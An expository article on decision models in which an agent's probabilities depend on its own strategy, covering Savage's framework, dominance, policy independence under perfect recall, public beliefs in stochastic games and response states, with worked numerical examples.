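# Decision models in which beliefs about the world depend on the agent's own strategy

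## States of the world, strategies and the independence assumption

Decision theory studies how an agent (a person, firm, government or machine) should choose when it does not know everything that affects the result. Applying the theory starts with a decision model, which specifies what the agent can do, what it does not know, and how much it would value each possible outcome. Most such models also assume, without stating it, that the agent's uncertainty about the world stays the same whichever option it is considering. This is often harmless, as when someone decides whether to take an umbrella, which does not change the weather. The assumption fails when the unknown is how customers will react to a price, what a rival has guessed about the agent's plans, or whether a forecast will come true once people have heard it.

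The usual vocabulary comes from *Foundations of Statistics* by the statistician Leonard Savage (1972; first edition 1954). Savage defined a *state* of the world as a description of it that leaves nothing relevant out. A *consequence* is anything that may happen to the person, and an *act* assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in the bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth that may be rotten.

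| Act | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

Turning the table into a model requires a *utility* function, which gives each consequence a number for how much the agent wants it, and a *prior*, which gives the agent's probabilities before it acts or observes anything. The prior assigns probabilities to the possible values of *world parameters*, which are unknown features of the world that affect the outcome. The only world parameter in this example is the egg's condition. A state in Savage's sense specifies the value of every world parameter.

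The cook may also have to decide what to do if the omelet is ruined. Savage handled this by splitting "break it into the bowl" into several acts, such as breaking the egg and having toast if the omelet fails, or breaking it and taking the family to a restaurant. Choosing a whole plan then counts as one decision. Such a plan is a *strategy*, a complete rule for what the agent does in each situation it may meet. Control theorists and machine-learning researchers call it a policy. Savage admitted that nobody could plan a picnic this way, let alone a life, and advised people to work with artificially small worlds, but he had no general criteria for picking them. This matters here because a modeller who picks too small a world can leave out the people who react to the strategy.

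### Two formulas for expected utility

Write $u(s,\theta)$ for the utility of what happens when the agent follows strategy $s$ and the world parameter has the value $\theta$. With one prior for all strategies, the expected utility of $s$ is

$$EU(s)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,u(s,\theta).$$

The alternative lets the probabilities vary with the strategy:

$$EU(s)=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid s)\,u(s,\theta).$$

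In the first formula, the strategy affects only the utility, so the agent uses the same probabilities over states of the world to evaluate every strategy. In the second, the strategy also affects the probabilities, so the weights used to average utility can differ between strategies. *Strategy independence* is the assumption that $p(\theta\mid s)=p(\theta)$ for every $s$, and under it the two formulas agree. For now, $p(\theta\mid s)$ means only the probability of $\theta$ that the agent uses when it evaluates $s$. Whether this should be an ordinary conditional probability is disputed.

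Whether the probabilities of states depend on the agent's choice can change which option ranks highest, as in the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. The argument appears as a cautionary example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version with numbers. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she didn't; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she didn't. If she uses a single probability $q$ of passing, not studying comes out ahead by $4q+6(1-q)$, which is at least 4 whatever $q$ is. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. With those probabilities, studying scores 0.1 and not studying scores −0.6, so the ranking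 reverses.

### Why Savage's framework needs a single prior

Savage could not simply have switched to the second formula. In his framework, an act is a function from states to consequences, and the agent has preferences among all such functions, including ones that nobody could carry out. Acts and states belong to separate sets, so the agent cannot assign a probability to "I choose act f", as the essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out. The conditional probability of a state given an act is therefore undefined.

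The deeper reason is that Savage wanted to derive probabilities from preferences rather than take them as given. If someone would rather bet on event E than on event F for the same prize, Savage infers that she thinks E is more probable. This inference works only if the probability of E is the same whichever bet she holds.

Baccelli (2019), in *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility*, describes a manager for whom the independence assumption fails. By recommending for or against a colleague's employee, she can move the probability of that employee's promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. A bet that pays her $100 if the promotion goes through gives her a reason to lobby for it, and one that pays $100 if it doesn't gives her a reason to lobby against it. If lobbying has no downside for her, each bet is worth as much to her as a three-in-four chance of $100. An observer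 who inferred her probabilities from her bets would conclude that she thinks the promotion is 75% likely to happen and 75% likely not to happen, which no single prior allows.

Savage's second postulate, P2, is the main postulate that rules out such cases. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event B, P2 requires that the preference between them not depend on what those shared consequences are. Suppose the manager fully controls whether a promotion in her own team happens, and let B be the event that it does. She strictly prefers a bet paying $60 on B to one paying $50 on B when both pay nothing otherwise. If both bets instead pay $100 when B does not happen, she will block the promotion, collect the $100 and be indifferent between the bets, which violates P2. Baccelli (2021) makes the general point in *Expected Utility in 3D* that if probabilities vary with the act while the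 utility function stays fixed, the agent's preferences violate Savage's axioms.

Savage's framework can sometimes describe an agent with influence, though decision theorists often write as if it could not. Baccelli separates the framework (acts, states and observed preferences) from Savage's expected-utility formula. An outside observer can still record the manager's choices as preferences among Savage's acts, and can represent them by valuing each bet at the highest expected utility that any of her available actions would give it. But the observer has to give up the single prior.

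Baccelli also found that behaviour alone may not reveal the dependence, because if the act changes utilities as well as probabilities, the two changes can cancel. Suppose an act pays 49, 25 or 1 in three states. An agent values this act at a sure 25 if she gives the states probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and her utility equals the payoff. Another agent gives it the same value if her utility for this act is the square root of the payoff and she thinks that choosing it makes the probabilities 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35. Choices that satisfy all of Savage's axioms therefore do not prove strategy independence, so the modeller has to examine how the situation works.

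Karni (2009), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, gave the second formula its own foundations by deriving action-dependent probabilities from preferences over plans for choosing both actions and bets as information comes in. In Baccelli's view, the drawback is that Karni's approach treats the agent's actions as observable, whereas an outsider may be unable to see the manager's lobbying.

### Dominance reasoning

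The student was appealing to dominance. One strategy *dominates* another if it does at least as well for every value of $\theta$ and strictly better for some value with positive probability. Dominance arguments are attractive because they seem to need no probabilities. In Savage's best-known example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next presidential election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy it. Savage called this rule the *sure-thing principle* and thought that hardly any other principle of decision was so readily accepted.

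*The Sure-Thing Principle* (Pearl, 2016) retells the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of the example, in which the election is for mayor and the businessman thinks that buying the property would improve the Democrat's chances. If he also thinks a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city, buying may be a good deal after either result but a terrible one before the election.

A line of algebra locates the failure. For any two strategies $s$ and $s'$,

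$$EU(s)-EU(s')=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid s)\,[u(s,\theta)-u(s',\theta)]+\sum_\theta [p(\theta\mid s)-p(\theta\mid s')]\,u(s',\theta).$$

The first sum compares the strategies state by state and is the only part that a dominance argument uses. The second sum is the value of making good states more likely, and it is zero under strategy independence. For the student, with $s$ as studying and $s'$ as not studying, the first sum is −4.2 and the second is +4.9, so studying is better by 0.7 overall even though it is worse in both columns of her table.

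Jeffrey and Pearl disagree about how much independence dominance needs. Jeffrey restricted the principle to cases where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. Pearl thinks this is too restrictive, because acts and states can be correlated without the acts affecting the states. His version instead requires the event to be equally probable under both acts when the agent deliberately performs them, so correlation alone does not invalidate the principle.

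### When the unknown is another player

The world parameter is often another agent's choice. In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and utilities that depend on the *strategy profile*, the list of what every player does. One can still treat a player's choice as ordinary decision-making under uncertainty. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), regarded other agents' acts, like chance events and natural disasters, as facts about an uncertain world.

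A *best response* is a strategy with the highest expected utility given the player's probabilities for what the others will do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Suppose Ann chooses up or down while Bob chooses left or right, and both get 1 from up-left or down-right and 0 otherwise. Both of those profiles are Nash equilibria. In up-left, for example, Ann would not gain by switching to down while Bob plays left, and Bob would not gain by switching to right while Ann plays up. This test again assumes strategy independence, because Bob's strategy stays fixed when Ann considers changing hers, even if it is a best response to hers.

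Under *commitment*, Ann fixes her strategy first and Bob sees it before he chooses. If $r(s)$ is Bob's best response to $s$, she maximises $u(s,r(s))$, which is the second formula with all the probability on $r(s)$. In the equilibrium test, she maximised $u(s,t)$ with Bob's strategy $t$ held fixed. Commitment helps her here because Bob goes left once he has seen her choose up, which removes the risk of a mismatch.

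This dependence can also hurt the agent. In an example adapted from an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you are choosing between two parties and want to avoid Bob, who wants to be wherever you are. Party A is worth 5 without him and 1 with him; party B is worth 3 without him and 0 with him. If Bob sees where you go, the best you can get is 1. If he can't, you could toss a fair coin and average at least 2 whichever party he goes to. The payoffs are the same in both situations, so a modeller also has to know whether Bob can see where you go to tell which calculation is right.

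### Three questions about a world parameter

People who notice that a prior seems to depend on the strategy tend to run together three different sources of dependence.

An agent's strategy sometimes causally affects the parameter she is uncertain about. For example, an insurance company that offers generous cover against house fires makes some customers careless and tempts others into arson, so the number of fires depends on the contract it chose. Economists call this moral hazard. Evidential and causal decision theorists agree that the probabilities of different numbers of fires must then vary with the contract. The company's choice should be judged by the influence it believes it has. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* therefore includes, among its conditions for a well-formed decision problem, that the agent does not *believe* she can causally influence which state obtains.

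An agent's strategy can be evidence about the parameter without affecting it. A man who keeps choosing to drink another glass of water has some reason to suspect diabetes, because the disease causes thirst. But drinking does not cause diabetes, and stopping would not cure it. Evidential decision theorists think this sort of evidence should change the weights, while causal decision theorists think it should not. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already acted on a guess about the agent's choice.

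**Does the agent's belief itself alter the parameter?** Someone who goes to bed convinced that he won't sleep lies awake worrying. If he had expected to sleep, he might have. He goes to bed at the same hour either way, so the difference comes from his belief, not his strategy. His belief is *self-referential*, meaning that it is about something that depends on the belief itself. Neither formula is enough here, because both take probabilities as inputs, and the probabilities he adopts help determine which probabilities are correct.

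The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes in the same situation. For example, a shopkeeper closes at five because he expects no customers after that, and he gets none because he is closed.

### The order of work

A modeller should first test the independence assumption by imagining a change of strategy and asking the three questions about each world parameter. The assumption can fail even when every combination of strategy and state is possible. The student could study and fail, or not study and pass, but her table is still misleading. If the probabilities don't change with the strategy, the modeller can use a single prior and rely on dominance arguments.

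If the state probabilities change with the act, the modeller can next try redefining the states. Savage did something similar for a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. He doubled the number of states so that each also specified whether it would. The student could likewise replace "will pass" with *response states*, such as "would pass only if she studied", which specify the result of every available act. Where this works, the modeller can keep a single prior and still use dominance. Where it doesn't, the modeller has to represent the dependence explicitly, by using $p(\theta\mid s)$ or, when the belief itself changes the parameter, by requiring probabilities that remain correct once the agent adopts them.

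## Checking whether a prior can be held fixed

To test strategy independence, a modeller fixes two strategies and compares the probability of each world parameter under both. Suppose a tram company is deciding whether to inspect tickets on 5% or 20% of trips. The chance of rain tomorrow is the same either way, so rain can have a single prior. The share of passengers without a ticket may well differ. Suppose it would be 12% with few inspections and 4% with many, and that the company carries 100,000 passengers a day and fines everyone it catches. It would then collect 600 fines a day under the first strategy and 800 under the second. A modeller who kept the share at 12% for both would predict 2,400 under the second.

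A prior cannot be held fixed if any two strategies lead to different probabilities. Finding no difference between one pair is not enough to justify a fixed prior, because another strategy might still change the probabilities. The best way to justify it is to go through the possible sources of dependence and rule each of them out.

| Source of the difference | Example | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
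| Causal influence | A farmer who sprays a field changes how many pests survive | The difference remains if a coin toss picks the strategy |
| A predictor or a common cause | People who take up running were often healthier to begin with | The difference disappears if an unpredictable coin toss picks the strategy |
| Other people's beliefs about the strategy | Passengers buy more tickets when they expect inspections | The difference disappears if the agent switches strategy in secret |
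| The agent's own position in its plan | A night guard loses count of his rounds, and his plan sets how many rounds there are | The difference disappears if the agent can always tell where it is |
| The agent's own belief | A speaker who expects to stammer is more likely to stammer | The probability changes when only the belief changes and the strategy stays the same |

A modeller who names the source can tell when the prior will change. The tram company influences its passengers through what they believe about inspections. On the first day of the new regime, they still expect few inspections, so 12% of them still ride without a ticket and the company does collect 2,400 fines. The old prior is therefore usable in a model of that day, but not in one of the following year.

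### Why an agent's own strategy drops out of its beliefs

Beliefs can also appear to depend on strategy when they depend only on evidence. An engineer who tests a machine every day usually ends up with different beliefs about it from one who hardly ever tests it, because the two have different evidence. If they happened to have the same evidence, they should have the same beliefs.

The control theorist Hans Witsenhausen studied this question in his 1975 paper *On Policy Independence of Conditional Expectations*. His relevant result assumes *perfect recall*, meaning that an agent never forgets what it has observed or done. Under that assumption, and with everyone else's strategy fixed, the agent's belief given its history does not depend on its own strategy.

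To see why, let the history $h$ consist of the agent's actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and the observation $o_t$ that follows each action $a_t$. Write $h_t$ for the part of the history that comes before $a_t$. The strategy may involve randomising, so let $s(a_t\mid h_t)$ be the probability that it gives to action $a_t$ after $h_t$. Let $q(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t)$ be the probability of the observation that follows if the world parameter is $\theta$. The probability that the parameter is $\theta$ and the agent has history $h$ is

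$$P_s(\theta,h)=p(\theta)\prod_t s(a_t\mid h_t)\prod_t q(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t).$$

To get the agent's belief, divide this by the sum of the same expression over all possible values of the parameter. The product of the $s$ terms is the same for every value, because the strategy can only respond to things that are in the history. It therefore appears as a common factor above and below the line, and cancels:

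$$P_s(\theta\mid h)=\frac{p(\theta)\prod_t q(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t)}{\sum_{\theta'}p(\theta')\prod_t q(o_t\mid\theta',h_t,a_t)}.$$

$s$ no longer appears on the right-hand side. The only restriction is that the history must be possible under the strategy, since otherwise the calculation divides zero by zero.

Suppose the engineer thinks that a machine is good with probability 0.6. She can probe it, and the probe comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the machine is good and 0.3 if it is bad. If she probes 90% of the time, the probability that the machine is good and she gets a positive probe is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432. The corresponding probability for a bad machine is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.108. After a positive probe, she should therefore believe that the machine is good with probability 0.432/0.54 = 0.8. If she probes only 20% of the time, the two probabilities fall to 0.096 and 0.024,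 but the answer is still 0.8, because her strategy affects how often she reaches each belief and not the belief itself.

| What she observes | Probability that the machine is good | How often, if she probes 90% of the time | How often, if she probes 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive probe | 0.8 | 54% | 12% |
| Negative probe | 0.3 | 36% | 8% |
| No probe | 0.6 | 10% | 80% |

A model with a single prior can still measure the value of gathering information. Suppose an agent believes a machine is good with probability 0.6. Running a good machine earns 10, running a bad one loses 10 and leaving it off earns nothing. Without a probe, she runs the machine and expects to earn 2. With one, she runs it only after a positive result and expects to earn 3.6. Before the cost of probing, a strategy that probes with probability 0.9 is therefore worth 3.44, and one that probes with probability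 0.2 is worth 2.32. She needs only the one prior to calculate both values.

The proof requires the prior $p(\theta)$ to be the same for every strategy. If the prior varies with the strategy, $p(\theta\mid s)$ replaces it in both formulas and does not cancel. For example, a supplier might be able to tell which customers rarely probe and send them worse machines, so that the prior probability of a good machine is 0.6 for an engineer who probes often and 0.3 for one who doesn't. After a positive probe, the first engineer should assign probability 0.8 to her machine being good, and the second 0.53. By the cancellation argument, updating introduces no new dependence on the strategy, but it doesn't remove a dependence already in the prior, so the modeller has to check the prior first.

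The result also allows the agent's actions to change the world. If each probe breaks a working machine 10% of the time just after giving its reading, an engineer who has seen one positive probe should believe that the machine now works with probability 0.72, however often she meant to probe. But before she starts, the probability that the machine will work afterwards is 0.546 if she probes 90% of the time and 0.588 if she probes 20% of the time. So the machine's later condition fails the two-strategy test, although its original condition passes. The proof covers such cases if $\theta$ stands for the whole sequence of the machine's conditions, with the probability of each change depending on the actions in the history.

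Engineers rely on this result when they design controllers. According to the Caltech notes *Lecture info patterns*, a single controller that remembers all its measurements and actions can perform just as well by basing each decision only on its current probability distribution over the state. It can compute this distribution without knowing which strategy produced the data.

Control theorists also study a more demanding property called *no dual effect*. A controller has no dual effect if its past actions don't change how uncertain it remains about the state after taking measurements. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, give an example where this fails. In a simple version, a controller pushes an object along a line, random disturbances leave its position with a variance of 2, and a sensor then reports only which side of zero it is on.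 If the controller doesn't push, both sides are equally likely, and the reading cuts the variance to about 0.73. If it pushes hard to the right, the sensor will almost certainly report "right", so the controller learns almost nothing from the reading. Two controllers with different strategies would still have the same belief if they made the same push and got the same reading.

### What an outside observer can infer

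The cancellation fails for anyone who sees an action but not the information behind it. Suppose a player is equally likely to be one of two *types* (a type describes a player's private information and beliefs), high or low. An observer sees whether the player acts but not which type she is. If the high type acts 90% of the time and the low type 10%, the observer's belief that an acting player is the high type should be

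$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=0.9.$$

If both types act equally often, the answer is 0.5. The observer has seen the same action in both cases, but what he should conclude from it depends on the player's strategy. The strategy now contributes 0.9 for one type and 0.1 for the other, so it is no longer a common factor. The player doesn't have this problem because she knows her type. An agent that forgets its earlier observations is in the observer's position when it reasons about its own past actions, which is why the proof needs perfect recall.

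The observer's belief depends on the strategy he thinks the agent has, and he may be wrong about it. Suppose he expects the high type to act 90% of the time and the low type 10%, but the low type has secretly started acting 90% of the time too. When he sees her act, he will still put the probability of the high type at 0.9, although the correct figure is now 0.5. If she had announced the change and he had believed her, he would have put it at 0.5. A modeller therefore has to decide whether a change of strategy would be public or secret before treating an observer's belief as a world parameter.

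Control theorists call it *signalling* when what one agent can learn depends on the actions and strategies of others. Signalling can complicate even simple problems. In 1968, Witsenhausen described a team problem with normally distributed random variables and quadratic costs in which the best strategies are not linear, though they would be if a single decision-maker had all the information.

### Several agents

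The positive result survives when there are several agents, provided that it is about one agent's own strategy. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information Part I*, proved this for a model in which the state of the world changes over time in response to everyone's actions and to chance. Each agent makes private observations, and all of them share some common ones. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history, $x$ the current state and $y_{-i}$ the other agents' private information. If agent $i$ follows strategy $g_i$ and the others follow $g_{-i}$, then with perfect recall

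$$P^{g_i,g_{-i}}(x,y_{-i}\mid h_i)=P^{g_{-i}}(x,y_{-i}\mid h_i).$$

The proof is by induction on time periods. Before anyone has acted, the agent's belief does not depend on any strategy. Suppose that in some period her belief about the state and the others' histories does not depend on $g_i$. To update it, she needs the probability that the others would take each possible set of actions, which comes from their strategies. She also needs the probability of the new state given everyone's actions, and the probability of the new observations given that state. She then divides by the total probability of what she has just observed. Her own strategy does not appear in this calculation because she already knows which action she took, so her updated belief does not depend on $g_i$ either.

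An agent's beliefs depend on the other agents' strategies, because she has to infer their private information from what they do. Tavafoghi and colleagues therefore warn that beliefs in problems with many agents generally depend on the past strategy profile. With a single agent, policy independence lets the modeller solve a problem one period at a time, so the work grows linearly with the number of periods instead of exponentially. With several agents, the modeller would have to solve each period for every way the agents' beliefs might be correlated, which is not practical.

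The theorem also takes the other agents' strategies, $g_{-i}$, as given, but these may change when agent $i$ changes hers. As long as passengers follow the same rule for buying tickets, the tram company should draw the same conclusion from a given set of inspection results, however often it planned to inspect. If passengers hear about the new plan and change their rule, $g_{-i}$ changes, and the company's belief must change too.

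A second part of the theorem covers secret changes of strategy. Suppose the other agents update their beliefs assuming that agent $i$ follows a certain strategy, but she privately switches to another. Her own belief given her history depends on the others' strategies and on what they assume about hers, but not on the strategy she actually follows. An analyst can therefore hold her belief at each history fixed when checking whether she would gain by deviating.

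### When public beliefs do not depend on strategies

Some games avoid the outside observer's problem. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) studies games in which two players jointly control a changing state, and divides each player's information into a private part and a part common to both. The *public belief* is the probability distribution over the current state and both players' private information, given only the common information. Updating this belief generally requires knowing the rule each player uses to turn private information into an action.

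Their key assumption, *strategy independence of beliefs*, removes this requirement. It holds if any two strategy profiles that could have produced the same common information lead to the same public belief. This is much stronger than the theorem on an agent's own strategy, because it concerns an observer who sees only the common information and it covers changes in both players' strategies. The modeller has to verify that the game satisfies it.

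The assumption holds when the players share all their observations and actions immediately, since there is then no private information. It also holds when they share everything after one period, because the observation behind an action is public by the time the action is, so there is nothing left to infer from the action. With a longer delay, the assumption generally fails. A player may already have affected the state through an action that is still private, and the probability of that action depends on the player's strategy.

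Private information can last longer without causing trouble if actions neither reveal it nor affect the state. For example, two forecasters could each keep private weather measurements for several days, as long as neither can affect the weather and their shared data don't include each other's actions. Private information can also be harmless when both players see a "global" state and each has a "local" state that only they see. This works if the next local states depend on the current global state, the players' actions and chance, but not on the current local states. Someone who sees a player's action may learn about that player's old local state, but this doesn't help them guess the new one. In the earlier example with two types, the player's type stayed the same, so her action still gave information about it.

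Researchers still use the assumption. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* (2026) applies it to agents that control a linear system and decide what to communicate to each other. The public belief is a normal distribution, and the rules for updating its mean and covariance are the same whatever strategies the agents use.

The assumption lets the analyst use backward induction, solving the last period first and then working towards the start. For each possible public belief in the last period, the analyst solves a one-period game in which that belief supplies the probabilities. The solution gives each player's expected cost for that belief. The analyst then moves back one period and adds these future costs to the current ones. This works because the next public belief depends only on the current one and on the newly shared information.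 Nayyar and colleagues proved that this procedure always finds a Nash equilibrium in finite games where players can randomise. It finds only equilibria in which the players use their common information solely through the public belief, so it can miss others.

A two-round game illustrates the method. The state is initially 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 sees it, while player 2 gets a reading that is wrong a third of the time. Each player picks 0 or 1, and then the picks and observations become public. If the picks match, the probability that the next state is 1 is 3/4 starting from state 0 and 1/2 starting from state 1. If they differ, it is 3/5 from either state. The second round therefore begins with one of only three public beliefs about the state, whatever strategies the players used.

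With the costs in the example, one equilibrium of the second round has both players pick 1 regardless of what they see. Player 1's expected cost is then the probability that the state is 1, and player 2's is zero. In the first round, player 1 must consider how the picks affect that probability. If player 2 picks the opposite of the reading and player 1 sees state 1, picking 0 has an expected total cost to player 1 of about 0.87 over the two rounds, compared with 0.90 for picking 1. Both players picking the opposite of what they see is an equilibrium of the first round, with an expected total cost of 47/60 to player 1 and 1/3 to player 2. The analyst has to solve only four small games, three for the second round and one for the first. Searching through complete strategies would be far slower, since each player has 2³⁴, or about 17 billion.

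Without the assumption, a secret change of strategy can leave the players with different versions of the public belief. If player 2 changes the rule linking private information to actions, player 1 keeps updating as if the old rule applied. Player 2 knows both the correct belief and player 1's mistaken one, and the best response may depend on both. The analyst can then no longer work backwards using a single public belief.

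Teams don't need the assumption because their members all have the same costs. Nayyar and colleagues first find the best rules for a team whose members can see one another's past rules. Members of the original team can't see these rules, but they can work them out from the plan they agreed on, so they do equally well. This argument fails for games, because a player who keeps to a rule when others would see and respond to any change might gain by changing it in secret. An equilibrium of the game with visible rules may therefore not be an equilibrium of the original game.

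*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) presents a method for games with signalling that lets public beliefs depend on strategies. Players base their decisions on a summary of their private and common information, and the analyst again works backwards from the last period. The method finds an equilibrium if every step has a solution. Ouyang and colleagues give an example in which this works, but caution that some games have no equilibrium of this form.

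## Redefining the states so that the strategy does not change their probabilities

When the probabilities of the states change with the strategy, the modeller can look for other states whose probabilities stay the same. In a simpler version of the student's exam example, passing is worth 100, failing is worth 0 and studying lowers her payoff by 10. Her chance of passing is 0.9 if she studies and 0.3 if she doesn't. With the states "pass" and "fail" and a single probability $q$ of passing, studying is worth $100q-10$ and not studying is worth $100q$, so not studying is better by 10 for every $q$. The correct values are 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 for studying and 0.3 × 100 = 30 for not studying.

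The mistake is in the columns of her table, which leave out the possibility that studying makes the difference. In the column "pass", she passes whether or not she studies. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's stricter definition of a state, under which anyone who knew the state would know the result of every action. "She will pass" does not meet this definition, because it doesn't settle what would happen if she changed her mind about studying.

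A *response state* specifies the result of each available act, so it meets Arrow's definition. The student has two acts and two possible results, which makes four response states. Let $x$ be the probability that she would pass whichever act she chose.

| Response state | Utility if she studies | Utility if she doesn't | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 90 | 100 | $x$ |
| Passes only if she studies | 90 | 0 | $0.9-x$ |
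| Passes only if she doesn't study | −10 | 100 | $0.3-x$ |
| Fails either way | −10 | 0 | $x-0.2$ |

The probabilities follow from the two she started with. If she studies, she passes in the top two rows, which must add up to 0.9. If she doesn't, she passes in the first and third, which must add up to 0.3. The last row is whatever remains. (The third row is unlikely but not absurd, since a student who revises all night may sleep through the exam.)

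Studying is now worth 90 × 0.9 − 10 × 0.1 = 80, and not studying is worth 100 × 0.3 = 30. The dominance argument no longer works, because studying is better by 90 in the second row. She can use one prior for both acts as long as her decision doesn't affect which row she is in. Which row she is in depends on things like her memory and the questions on the paper. Her decision only determines which of the row's two results occurs.

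Schipper traces this construction to Richard Jeffrey and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), Gibbard and Harper start from the idea that a rational person facing a major decision asks, for each act, what would happen if she performed it. A response state is a complete set of answers, one for each act.

### What the data leave open

No probability can be negative, so $x$ must lie between 0.2 and 0.3. Nothing else in the example narrows it down, and more data of the same kind would not help. A school could measure the 0.9 and the 0.3 as precisely as it liked by randomly assigning thousands of students to study or not, but it would never see both results for the same student. Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, makes the point with a patient who has an operation at one hospital and can never find out how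 the same operation would have gone at another.

The gap does no harm to the choice between studying and not studying. Write $r(s)$ for the result that response state $r$ lists for strategy $s$. Then

$$EU(s)=\sum_r P(r)\,u(s,r(s))=\sum_c P(r(s)=c)\,u(s,c),$$

where $c$ runs over the possible results. The right-hand side contains only the probability of each result under $s$. It doesn't matter how the results of different strategies go together, and this is why $x$ cancelled out of the 80 and the 30.

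Other questions do depend on $x$. Suppose a tutor could tell the student which row she was in before she decided. She would then study only in the second row, and her expected utility would be $111-90x$. The tutor's information therefore raises her expected utility by 13 if $x$ is 0.2, but by only 4 if $x$ is 0.3. If she has studied and passed, the probability that she would have failed without studying is $(0.9-x)/0.9$, which ranges from 67% to 78%. If she would regret having studied for an exam she would have passed anyway, the utilities would also have to change.

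A modeller has to make an assumption to get a value for $x$. If studying can never cause a student to fail, the third row has probability zero and $x$ is 0.3. If the two results are independent, $x$ is 0.27. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that choosing a prior without information is arbitrary, and that Savage's axioms are less compelling for states that a theorist has constructed than for states that arise naturally. Their argument seems right for $x$, so it is safer to work out the answer at both ends of the range than to pick a number in the middle.

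### Too many states, and acts that make no sense

With $n$ possible consequences and $m$ acts, there are $n^m$ response states. If the student had hiring a tutor as a third act, the four states would become eight. With five grades and ten study plans, there would be 9,765,625. Treating strategies as acts makes the number much larger. A student who decides in advance which of the next ten evenings to spend studying has 1,024 plans, and even if she can only pass or fail, the number of response states has 309 digits.

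Most of these states may be impossible. In Karni's version of Savage's omelet problem, three acts and five distinguishable consequences make 125 states. But breaking the egg into the bowl can lead to only two of the consequences, and breaking it into the saucer to another two. Throwing it away can lead to only one, since nobody finds out whether an unopened egg was good. That leaves four states. In two of them, the egg would turn out good if broken into one container and rotten if broken into the other. If the cook is sure that this can't happen, only Savage's "good" and "rotten" remain.

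Savage derived probabilities from an agent's preferences among all functions from states to consequences. Schipper points out that some of these functions are *incoherent*, because they assign to some state a consequence that no available act could produce there. In the student example, ignoring the cost of studying, there are 16 ways to assign "pass" or "fail" to the four response states. One of them assigns "pass" to every state, including the one in which she fails whatever she does. Dropping impossible states doesn't always solve this problem.

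Only four of the 16 acts are coherent: studying, not studying, doing whichever would lead to a pass, and doing whichever would lead to a fail. She could carry out the last two only if she knew her response state. If all response states are allowed and there are at least two consequences, any act with the same consequence in every state is incoherent. This is awkward for economists, who use such constant acts to measure attitudes to risk.

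Schipper considers three ways out and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs:

- The modeller can keep only those states in which every consequence is available through some act. For the student, this means giving "passes either way" and "fails either way" probability zero. Her own figures rule that out, because $x$ is at least 0.2.
- The modeller can keep all the states but only the coherent acts. All four of the student's coherent acts have the same result in "passes either way", and likewise in "fails either way", so her choices among them reveal nothing about how probable she thinks those two states are.
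- The modeller can accept incoherent acts. When Aumann complained to Savage in 1971 about acts such as getting sunshine if it rains, Savage was willing to put up with them until something better came along. It is still unclear how an experimenter would offer anyone such a choice.

These difficulties matter for inferring probabilities from choices. But a student who already has the probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 can use response states without ranking any impossible acts.

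A larger state space also makes it harder to tell whether someone is violating Savage's axioms. In an experiment devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. It seems natural to prefer a $100 bet on red to one on green, but a bet on "green or blue" to one on "red or blue". This pattern violates the sure-thing principle. But if someone suspects that the urn contains 30 balls of each colour and one extra ball, and that drawing the extra ball would make only the bets on red and on "green or blue" pay, she would value the bets on red and green at about $34 and $33, and those on "green or blue" and "red or blue" at about $67 and $66. Her choices then maximise expected utility, though they would seem to violate the axioms to an observer who left out the extra ball.

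### Keeping the states and letting the agent influence them

Economists have also developed theories that keep states like "pass" and "fail" and allow the agent to change their probabilities. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, uses the example of an archer at the Olympics. For a prize of $100, he doesn't care whether he bets on winning, losing or a coin toss, but for $100,000 he might prefer to bet on losing and then miss on purpose.

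Drèze tests for this kind of influence by varying when a coin is tossed. Suppose the toss decides whether the archer gets the $100,000 for winning or for losing, and he cares only about the money. He can give himself any chance of winning from 0 to 0.5. If the coin lands before he shoots, he tries his best when winning pays and misses on purpose when losing pays, so he gets the prize with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. If it lands afterwards, his chance of getting the prize is 0.5 however he shoots. For the same reason, tax offices choose which returns to audit after the returns have come in.

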